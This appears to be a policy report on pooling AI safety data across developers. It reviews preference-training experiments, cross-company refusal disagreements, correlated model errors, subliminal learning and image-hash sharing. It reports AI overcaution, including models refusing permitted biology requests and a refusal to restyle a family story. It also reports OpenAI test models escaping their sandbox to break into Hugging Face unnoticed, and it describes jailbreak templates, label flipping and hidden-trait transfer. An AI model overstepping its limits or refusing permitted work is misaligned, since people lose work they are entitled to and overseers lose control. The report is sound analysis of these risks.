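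Borrowed pairs can also be too easy. The size of the training update from a pair is proportional to 1 minus the probability σ gives the preferred answer. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once that probability reaches 99%. If the two answers came from different models, phrasing alone may distinguish them. The model can then reach 99% by learning the phrasing, after which it gets almost no further training on whether the content is safe.

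### Own answers and borrowed ones

Early evidence on adding outside safety examples was encouraging. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied models trained to follow instructions but with little training in refusing any. Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the training examples, made the models much safer with little loss of ability on standard tests. With too many such examples, the models began refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

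A frontier developer starts from a model that already declines most plainly harmful requests, and needs to fix the remaining failures. The experiment closest to that situation is by Wang and colleagues. They first trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mristral and Qwen families, to imitate 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from SafeRLHF. Then they took 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, built preference pairs for them in seven ways, and trained each model on each version with DPO. They tested the resulting models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o graded each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

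| How the pairs were made | Successful attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 14% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs, judged by people | 27% | 26% |
| Best and worst from a pool of six small models | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 56% | 54% |
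| A larger open model's answer preferred to the model's own | 50% | 55% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer preferred to the model's own | 64% | 57% |

With only 100 requests per test, a gap of a few points for any one model could be due to chance. But each of the six models had its lowest rate when trained on its own answers, and repeating the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF gave results in the same direction.

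The bottom three rows, which pair an outside answer with the model's own, show the worst results. In the GPT-4o version, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple classifier could tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had more or less learned to recognize whose answer it was, and had learned little about safety. They tried to remove the cue the models were using, but it was subtler than the differences they corrected. Matching the answers' lengths lowered the attack rate only from 51% to 49%, matching their relevance to the question left it at 53%, and removing odd formatting raised it to 60%.

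This is a problem for pooled refusal examples in particular, because the obvious way to use one in preference training is to pair its answer with the receiving model's own bad answer, which is the recipe in the last row of the table. The recipes gave nearly identical results on five standard tests of general ability, so a firm might not notice the damage unless it ran a safety test.

The experiment has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the usual refusal phrases. By that measure, training on answers from the pool of 11 models worked better than training on a model's own answers, with average attack success rates of 36% and 54% respectively. Perhaps the models trained on their own answers deflected requests without a stock apology, which would fit the lower harm scores GPT-4o gave them. But OpenAI's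 experience with its own grader is a reason not to trust any automatic judge too far. The table also compares the recipes only with one another, so it can't show whether training on borrowed pairs made a model safer than it was before. The models are also tiny by current standards.

Even the winning recipe relied heavily on outside sources. Its prompts came from SafeRLHF, as did half of the examples in the earlier imitation stage. The model being trained supplied only the answers, and an outside reward model chose the best and worst of them.

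Research outside safety has found a similar pattern in models that have already had some tuning. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, while training on EuroLLM's own answers improved them in 10 of 14 settings. The smaller model's poorer writing doesn't readily explain the difference, since the same kind of data had helped aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings.

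There is evidence on the other side. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a base version of Mistral, one without the usual post-training, on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It improved more than it did on its own pairs, as measured by how often a judge preferred its answers in general conversation. When the same study turned to two models that their makers had already tuned, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, borrowed pairs did worse than their own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise found that which kind works better depends on the stage of training. ("On-policy" data is the term for answers written by the model in training.)

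So a startup with a raw model could gain a lot from a shared set of answers, but a leading developer, which has more to contribute, would probably gain much less.

Using a model's own answers has drawbacks too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that somebody has to judge the fresh answers, which can become expensive if done throughout training. A less expensive compromise is to generate one batch in advance and mix it with existing data. In safety training, a well-behaved model also seldom produces the bad answer each pair needs. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that after Mixtral, an open model, was trained to reason about safety policies before replying, its answers to the same prompt were too alike to give useful pairs.

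A rival's red-team prompts could help here, because a prompt that still breaks the firm's model makes that model produce its own bad answer. The firm can pair that answer with a better one from the same model and train on the pair. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already allows members to use a shared attack to generate training data, and these experiments give no evidence that adding the sender's answers would improve the results. Shared graders might also be useful, but only if the firms agreed on what a good answer was.

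### Whose refusal is correct

Frontier models often respond differently to requests that pit one reasonable value against another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a manager with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how far it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

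The researchers designed the requests to cause trouble, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. But many of the differences were between one company's models and another's. For example, the Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok gave more to efficiency. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse sensitive requests outright, while the Claude models tended to decline more gently and give some explanation.

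Models given the same written rules can still disagree about whether a reply follows them. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues gave it to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each to judge whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models complied. Claude found problems in 48% of the replies and the other two in about 36%. Any two judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

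In one disputed case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, to share with friends. The model declined and suggested leaving the story in its original form. Gemini and Claude judged this reply against the same rules. Gemini considered it a proper way to push back against a request that didn't serve the user's interests, while Claude considered it a violation because the rules let users transform material that belongs to them. The reply would therefore enter a shared pool as an example of a good refusal or as a mistake, depending on who labeled it.

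Rules can also fail to cover differences that matter to users. When asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested lawful ways to stay safe. The judges found that all the replies followed the rules, so a pool that recorded only that judgment would not distinguish the helpful replies from the curt ones.

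The disagreement is smaller for the most serious requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested a range of models on the same harmful requests and found compliance rates from 8% to 38%. Across all the models, the non-compliance rate was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialized advice. Some of the requests for specialized advice may have been milder. Still, firms that wanted to pool refusal examples would find it much easier to start with violent crime than with medical or financial advice.

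Biology is one of the subjects the Forum's members care most about, but companies disagree on which biology requests their models should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 research requests about designing proteins. The requests came in groups of three that described the same task but changed the target protein, which was harmless in one, borderline in another and officially listed as dangerous in the third. In May 2026, outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Refusals could be predicted from the company that made a model but not from its country of origin. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, though with so few models per company the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 78.

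The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals in their own work, so they had some reason to look for excessive caution. But they also checked whether the models that refused more were better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at this, although it ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than its predecessors and no better at catching dangerous requests. A refusal example may therefore be out of date even at the company that wrote it, if the company has since changed which requests it refuses.

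Refusals collected from a rival's service are also risky to train on. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% fell under the same reason code, as if they came from a few fixed templates. Weidener and colleagues think the difference between companies probably lies in the whole service, including any filters around the model, and not necessarily in the model's weights. A company can tolerate a filter that refuses too much because it can adjust the filter or switch it off for approved customers. A rival that trained on the filter's refusals would build the same excessive refusal into its model, where it is much harder to undo.

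Half of the models that Weidener and colleagues compared on the dangerous tier expressed reservations and then helped with part of the task. Neither "refused" nor "complied" accurately describes this response, and the companies may well disagree about whether it is the ideal answer or the worst one.

Companies' models differ in how they respond as well as in what they refuse. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examined what 60 models do when a user pushes them to give way. Whether a model named the user's feelings, gave a warning or offered an alternative depended largely on which company had made it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, while most of the newer models usually explained theirs. Customers recognize a product partly by such habits, which are also the kind of surface feature that preference training can pick up.

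A pool made up only of refusals would be biased toward the strictest company's policy on each subject. Suppose one of six companies declines to discuss drug interactions without a doctor present and the other five answer. The strict company contributes 500 refusals on the subject and the others contribute nothing, so a model trained on the pool gets 500 examples of declining and none of helping. This would likely produce the exaggerated caution that Bianchi and colleagues observed.

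The pool could correct for this by also collecting helpful answers to borderline questions, and by labeling every example with the rule it follows so that a recipient could drop examples whose rules it rejects. But the labeled examples would reveal each company's rules to its competitors, case by case. It would be simpler to share only the prompts and let each company write or generate its own answers. This would also avoid the problem with training on borrowed answers, and might make the companies' models a little less likely to fail in the same ways.

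### Misuse of released data

Attackers can learn from safety data which attacks work and which requests a company considers dangerous. The data may also contain harmful answers, as the rejected responses in preference pairs. Someone training a model can reverse the labels so that the model is rewarded for harmful answers instead of discouraged from giving them.

Published safety data probably adds little for someone who only wants a model that never refuses. Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes strip the guardrails from a downloadable model anyway. The harmful answers in the data are more worrying, and how worrying depends on which model produced them. Answers from a small 2023 model contained little of use to an expert, or even a determined amateur. A frontier model of 2026 might produce a rejected answer in biology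 or computer security that is correct and hard to find elsewhere. Anthropic's 2022 release of its transcripts is therefore a weak precedent for publishing similar records now.

Restricting the data to a pool reduces the number of readers, but somebody still has to store it. In July 2026, Perrigo reports, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their isolated environment and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a specialist host of AI models. OpenAI's staff hadn't directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days. A body that held six developers' best attacks could suffer a similar break-in. Leaving the harmful answers out of the pool would limit what a thief could get, and the experiments on borrowed answers suggest that the members would lose little without them.

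### Privacy and consent

The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models were paid, and a company can tell its testers in advance that it may share their transcripts. But many of the most informative failures happen to customers after release. Suppose a night nurse at a small island clinic asks a chatbot about a dosing error and gets dangerous advice. Other developers would want to see that conversation, but if the clinic has only two night nurses, removing the nurse's name would do little to hide who asked. The conversation also describes a patient, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything.

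Consent is a problem even for the nurse, because someone who lets a company use their conversations to improve its product has not obviously agreed to let five competitors train on them. Language models sometimes repeat training data word for word, so details of the case could turn up in another company's product. If the nurse later wanted the conversation deleted, the first company would have to pass the request to the others, and none of them could easily remove its influence from a model they had already trained.

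Firms could exchange fingerprints of the text instead, as they do with terrorist and child-abuse images, but nobody can learn from a fingerprint why a model failed. A more useful approach is to extract something general from real conversations and build new examples from it. Zhang and colleagues did a version of this, starting with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had seen Claude models express in real use, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They paired the values at random and had AI models write requests that brought each pair into conflict. The requests reflect real use to some extent, without repeating anything a user typed.

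The collection has too few cases of real biological and chemical danger, where a pool would need them most, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write about sensitive subjects and safety filters blocked many of the high-risk requests. The method also can't reproduce a failure that nobody has thought of. In the nurse's case, it would be better for the company's own testers to recreate the failure with an invented clinic and patient, confirm that the model still gives the dangerous advice, and share that prompt. This takes skilled staff time for every incident, and some failures will depend on the details that the testers had to change.

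## Experiments on models trained from the same data

If companies train on the same data, their models might start to fail on the same requests. At present, when one company's model gives dangerous advice, another's may refuse. Pooling could make every model safer but also remove that difference. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the models' failures differ now and how much of that difference comes from training data.

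### Three models, failing separately or together

Suppose three companies' models each wrongly comply with 2% of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, so one model's compliance doesn't make the others more or less likely to comply. Suppose also that pooling would cut each model's rate to 0.5%. At worst, it would also make the failures identical, so all three models would wrongly comply with the same requests.

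| Share of dangerous requests | Before pooling: 2% each, independent | After pooling: 0.5% each, still independent | After pooling: 0.5% each, identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three complies | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two particular models both comply | 0.04% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| All three comply | 0.0008% | 0.00001% | 0.5% |

The 5.9% is 1 − 0.98³, and the 0.0008% is 0.02³.

An attacker who can try every model is worse off after pooling, even if the models all end up failing on the same requests. The share of requests that succeed on at least one model falls from 5.9% to 0.5%. People attempting misuse can usually try every model, because almost anyone can open accounts with three companies.

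But pooling reduces protection in a system that relies on one model to catch another's failures. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses one company's model to write replies to customers and another company's model to check them. If the checker misses dangerous replies to exactly the requests it would have complied with itself, those replies get through 0.04% of the time before pooling and 0.5% after. With a third model as a second checker, pooling raises the risk 625-fold.

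### The theory of monoculture

Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a failure that hits every user at once. In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. A ranking algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own recruiters, so each firm has reason to use it. But if they all use it, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with a separate ranking it could have hired its own first choice. Two less accurate but independent rankings can therefore produce better hires overall than one more accurate ranking used twice.

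In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that when decision-making systems share components, the same people are more likely to be rejected repeatedly. An able job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects has a fair chance with the next if the employers make independent mistakes, but may be rejected everywhere if their systems share components. The researchers' experiments supported the hypothesis for shared training data.

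*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a less pessimistic result. It puts an upper limit on the possible loss from monoculture in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But all these theories compare shared systems with independent ones, and language models have never been independent of one another.

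### How alike models' mistakes already are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used one dataset of 71 models answering about 14,000 questions and another of 349 models answering about 12,000. In the first, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed somewhat more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, regardless of who made them.

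Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, so part of the agreement is due to the questions rather than the models. The researchers also simulated a job market, which partly avoids this problem. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Random ranking would have left only about 0.3% of applicants without any interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably unsuited to the job.

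In a fuller version of the market, where each firm could hire only one person, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used one model, and best when they used the newest model from each AI company. The newest models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Pooling safety data would involve the same kind of trade-off between similarity and accuracy.

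Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two excellent models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond what independent models would show:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

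Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than independence would give, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

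Nine models then judged whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. So a model does tend to overlook the mistakes it would make itself, as assumed in the pharmacy example, but not always.

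The same study found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. This suggests that pooling may have diminishing returns, since each member's model would have less to learn from the others' judgments as the models became more alike.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Most work from 2026 also found high similarity. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong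 tended to give the same answer and could outvote it.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a leading group failed together on about 3% of questions, well above what the correlations between pairs would predict. This was still true when the group had only one model per company. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys, but the result suggests that estimating the safety of several layers of checks from how often two models fail together may understate the risk.

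In at least one clear exception, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, while a group of poorer models averaged 0.90. Similarity evidently depends a lot on the task, so high similarity on exam questions doesn't establish that models will respond similarly to dangerous requests.

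The evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Answers from different models averaged 71% to 82% on a scale of similarity in meaning. Unrelated answers scored 10% to 20%, but those were answers to different requests.

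Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter comparison. Answers to the same request scored about 70% for similarity even when they expressed different ideas, so much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same question. But pairs in the original study were still two to three times as likely to score above 80% as pairs with different ideas. In the critics' own sample, 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. However, people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither team had a sound sample of human answers to compare with the models'.

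### Overlap on dangerous requests

The worked example uses figures for harmful replies from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. An AI judge labelled 1,535 replies harmful, or 3.7% of all replies, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two people on a sample. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, including 159 where exactly one model did and 18 where all seven did.

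These failures were correlated but not identical. If the models had failed independently at the same rates, nearly 1,400 prompts would have caused at least one model to fail, and almost certainly none would have caused all seven to fail. Instead, a prompt that caused any model to fail did so for about three models on average. These counts imply that when one model failed, another model picked at random failed on the same prompt at least 45% of the time.

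This changes the result of the worked example. If each model still fails on 2% of requests, but the second also fails on 45% of the requests that get past the first, both fail on 0.9% of requests, not 0.04%. Pooling that cuts each model's failure rate to 0.5% now helps the pharmacy too, even if it makes both models fail on the same requests. In general, if two models already share more than a quarter of their failures, a fourfold cut in each model's failure rate means fewer requests get past both, even if their failures become identical.

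Pooling isn't worth it for a system that layers many models, where a prompt succeeds only if every model fails. The seven models here all failed together on 0.3% of the prompts. If pooling cut their average failure rate to a quarter and made their failures identical, that figure would rise to 0.9%. An attacker who could try each of the seven separately would still be much worse off, because the share of prompts that worked on at least one would fall from 8.5% to 0.9%.

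The 45% figure is probably too high for models from different companies. Three of the seven models were Gemma models, and 43 prompts worked on all three and on none of the others. The models are also small and rather old, and many of the malicious prompts tried to override a model's instructions rather than obtain dangerous knowledge. Still, it is clearly wrong to assume that models fail independently, which is the assumption that makes pooling look so harmful to anyone using one model to check another.

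### How much sameness would pooling add?

Defenders of pooling can reply that AI companies already train on much of the same web text, hire some of the same labeling contractors and read the same published methods. If their models already share many failures, pooling can only spread the ones they don't share. To measure how many more failures pooling would spread, researchers need to separate the effect of safety data from the effects of everything else the models have in common.

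Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came close to doing this. They took 75 small public models, three pre-trained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They then safety-trained two copies of every model on the same set of examples, in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. Each model answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared which prompts worked on which models.

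| What two models had in common | Correlation between the prompts that worked on them | Chance that a prompt that nearly always worked on one nearly always worked on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data, pre-training text and the pre-training run itself | 0.984 | 75% |
| Safety data and pre-training text | 0.811 | 61% |
| Safety data only | 0.779 | 59% |

Repeating the pre-training on the same text changed a model's weaknesses much more than switching to a different text did. Of 91 templates for disguising a harmful request, the most effective one against one model was also the most effective against another model pre-trained on the same text in only 27% of pairs. So training on the same safety data doesn't make models fail identically, and the worst case in the worked example is too pessimistic for companies that pre-train their own models.

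The models still failed in similar ways. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 92% as well on models with different pre-training text. This supports pooling red-team logs, since a company's strongest attacks are likely to be worth testing on other companies' models. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the similarity came from the shared safety data, because all 150 models were trained on it. Some of the similarity came from the prompts themselves, because almost every model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the best-disguised ones.

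The largest of these models had a billion parameters. The automatic judge often misclassified refusals as compliance, but the researchers' own labels for four of the models showed the same pattern. Chang and colleagues also trained three of the base models on a different set of safety data, and separate pre-training runs made about as much difference as before. The most informative comparison for pooling would be between copies of one base model trained on different safety data. If their weaknesses differed as much as those of unrelated models, sharing the data would remove a source of variety.

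Other studies suggest that post-training can matter a great deal. Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1 have the same base weights and differ only in post-training. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured their preferences among 15 outcomes and found a correlation of 0.05 between the two models. Llama's preferences correlated much more strongly, at 0.60, with those of DeepSeek, which shares no weights with it. This is only one pair of models, and the study measured preferences rather than vulnerability to jailbreaks, but it shows that models with the same base weights don't necessarily behave alike.

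Some evidence also suggests that post-training unrelated models on the same data makes them more alike. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. When used as judges, these models favored their own answers less than the developers' tuned versions did, perhaps because the two models' answers had become more alike. Some of the bias remained. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two model families through post-training and found that preference training made their answers more similar in meaning, while differences in layout grew in some respects and shrank in others.

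Pooled answers would therefore probably make models more alike than pooled prompts would, since companies sharing only prompts still write their own replies. But pooled prompts may also lead companies to cut back their own testing because the pool seems to cover it. Their models would then resist the pooled attacks but all remain vulnerable to any that nobody contributed. Members could reduce this risk by continuing to pay for independent red-teaming, though that would give up some of the savings that made pooling attractive.

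### Hidden traits in model-written data

Data written by a model can also pass on traits that are not visible in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent with an open Qwen model.

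A reviewer of pooled data could not detect a love of cats, or a more harmful trait, in a list of numbers, but in the original experiments such traits passed from teacher to student only when both models started from the same weights. According to Cloud and colleagues' theory, if two models start out identical, a small change that moves the student toward the teacher's numbers also tends to move it toward the teacher's other traits. The same numbers have no such effect on a model that started from different weights.

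Later researchers disagree about how strict this condition is. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models under many training settings and counted the runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student (160 million parameters each) | Runs that beat every comparison student | Typical gain in those runs |
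|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

So the trait can pass between models with different starting weights, but the effect is usually faint, although the largest gain in the bottom row was 61 points. Experiments with larger models found no such transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports failed attempts to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of that skill to a copy of its own base model through answers to unrelated questions, but a student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a comparison student.

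The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and that it mostly vanished if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues produced it with ordinary fine-tuning in a small model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA.

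Frontier developers pre-train their own models from different starting weights, so a rival's data is unlikely to change their models in this way. Smaller companies that build on the same downloadable model have more reason to worry, so a pool that admitted them should record which model generated each answer.

Ordinary prose may be a bigger problem than numbers because it can carry a bias through its meaning, even between models without matching weights. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simple dataset of concise answers passed biases from one model family to another, and none of the defenses the researchers tried could reliably detect the biases in the data.

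### When the common dataset is wrong

A contaminated shared dataset will affect every company that uses it, whether the cause is sabotage or a mistake. Suppose one of six companies updates its automatic grader, and the new version marks 4,000 sound answers about insulin doses as harmful. If the company keeps its data to itself, only its model becomes too cautious about insulin, and a diabetic customer can get a better answer elsewhere. If the mislabeled answers go into a pool, all six models may become too cautious. Platforms that share fingerprints of banned images face a similar problem when a lawful picture gets onto the list.

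The mistake would also be harder to notice. A company often discovers that its model is behaving oddly because a competitor's model behaves differently, and once the insulin answers had spread, there would be no difference. OpenAI's staff found the faults in their jailbreak grader partly because Claude refused in a different style from their own models.

Pooling does help once somebody finds the mistake, because one warning reaches every member. To act on the warning, members need to know who contributed each entry and which of their models trained on it. They could also train a small test model with and without each new contribution before using that contribution in a product. Each company should keep some of its safety tests out of the pool and have them written by people who haven't seen the shared data, since a test drawn from the same source as the training examples would probably contain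 the same mistake about insulin.

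## Shared databases of terrorist and child-abuse images

Meta, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies compete for users, yet they help one another find images of child abuse and terrorist propaganda. They mostly exchange hashes, which serve as fingerprints of the images, without passing on the images themselves. Platforms have faced the risk for years that one company's mistake will spread through a shared list. This sharing is the clearest case of rival technology firms pooling safety material, and some AI developers already take part.

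### How a fingerprint finds a picture

Exact hashes, which could reveal copied prompts, work poorly for pictures because saving a photograph at a lower quality changes its hash. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which depend on what a picture looks like.

To compute a simple perceptual hash, a program removes the color from a picture and shrinks it to a grid nine squares wide and eight high. It then compares each square with its neighbor to the right, and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a fingerprint of 64 digits. Resizing the picture barely alters the layout of light and dark, so only a few digits change, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. A platform can therefore check uploads without ever having a copy of the original pictures, by computing the fingerprint of each upload and looking for one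 on the shared list that differs in, say, six digits or fewer.

PhotoDNA, the best-known system of this type, uses a more elaborate fingerprint. Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed it in 2009, according to the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020).

The platform has to choose how many digits can differ between two fingerprints that count as a match. If the digits of unrelated pictures were random, a platform with 100 million uploads a day and a list of a million fingerprints would get about 450 false matches a day if it allowed up to six digits to differ. Allowing ten would catch more edited copies but raise the false matches to about a million a day. Real pictures aren't random and real fingerprints are longer, so these figures only illustrate the tradeoff.

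### Three programs

American law doesn't require platforms to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report any they become aware of, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. Its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Other organizations contribute too. Google has supplied more than 2.6 million hashes, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has human assessors look at every image it hashes, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

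The list is useful because offenders circulate the same material repeatedly, so one careful judgment by an analyst can make many later ones unnecessary. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

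The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a separate database for terrorist material. Companies decide for themselves what to add, within shared categories. GIFCT also alerts its members when an attacker broadcasts violence online, so that they can hash the footage before it spreads. It activated this alert system seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), and a record number of times in 2026. Anthropic joined in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are also members, but GIFCT's *Membership* does not list OpenAI.

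Lantern is a newer program of the Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety. Lantern's members share "signals" about offenders, which can be account details and web addresses as well as hashes. In one case Meta passed on signals from a police investigation, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales of abuse material. Block would have had trouble identifying those payments without the signals, because payments look much the same whatever they are for.

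| | NCMEC's list | GIFCT's database | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 78 with access, end of 2025 | 44 members, November 2026 (not all use the database) | 31, end of 2025 |
| Volume | 12.1 million hashes | 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 items, end of 2024 | 983,602 signals in 2025 |
| Who checks an entry first | NCMEC's analysts | The company that adds it | The company that adds it |
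| Reported results | No count of matches | No count of removals | About 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content acted on in 2025 |

The figures come from NCMEC, GIFCT (2025), GIFCT (2026) and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Only Lantern publishes results, and they are mixed. In 2024, its signals led companies to act against 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Both numbers fell by more than two-thirds in 2025, although companies shared many more signals. The number of pieces of content they acted against more than doubled, from 7,048.

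The Tech Coalition warns that changes in how companies process signals and track results affect these comparisons. Reporting results is also voluntary, so the totals are minimums. The Coalition acknowledges that members shared fewer account details than before and that some signals concern old activity that the recipients have already dealt with. Account details made up only 0.7% of the signals in 2025, yet most of the successes it describes depended on them, so the number of entries in a pool is a poor measure of its value. Similarly, Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse material in AI training data, but none of the reports contained usable information about an offender or victim.

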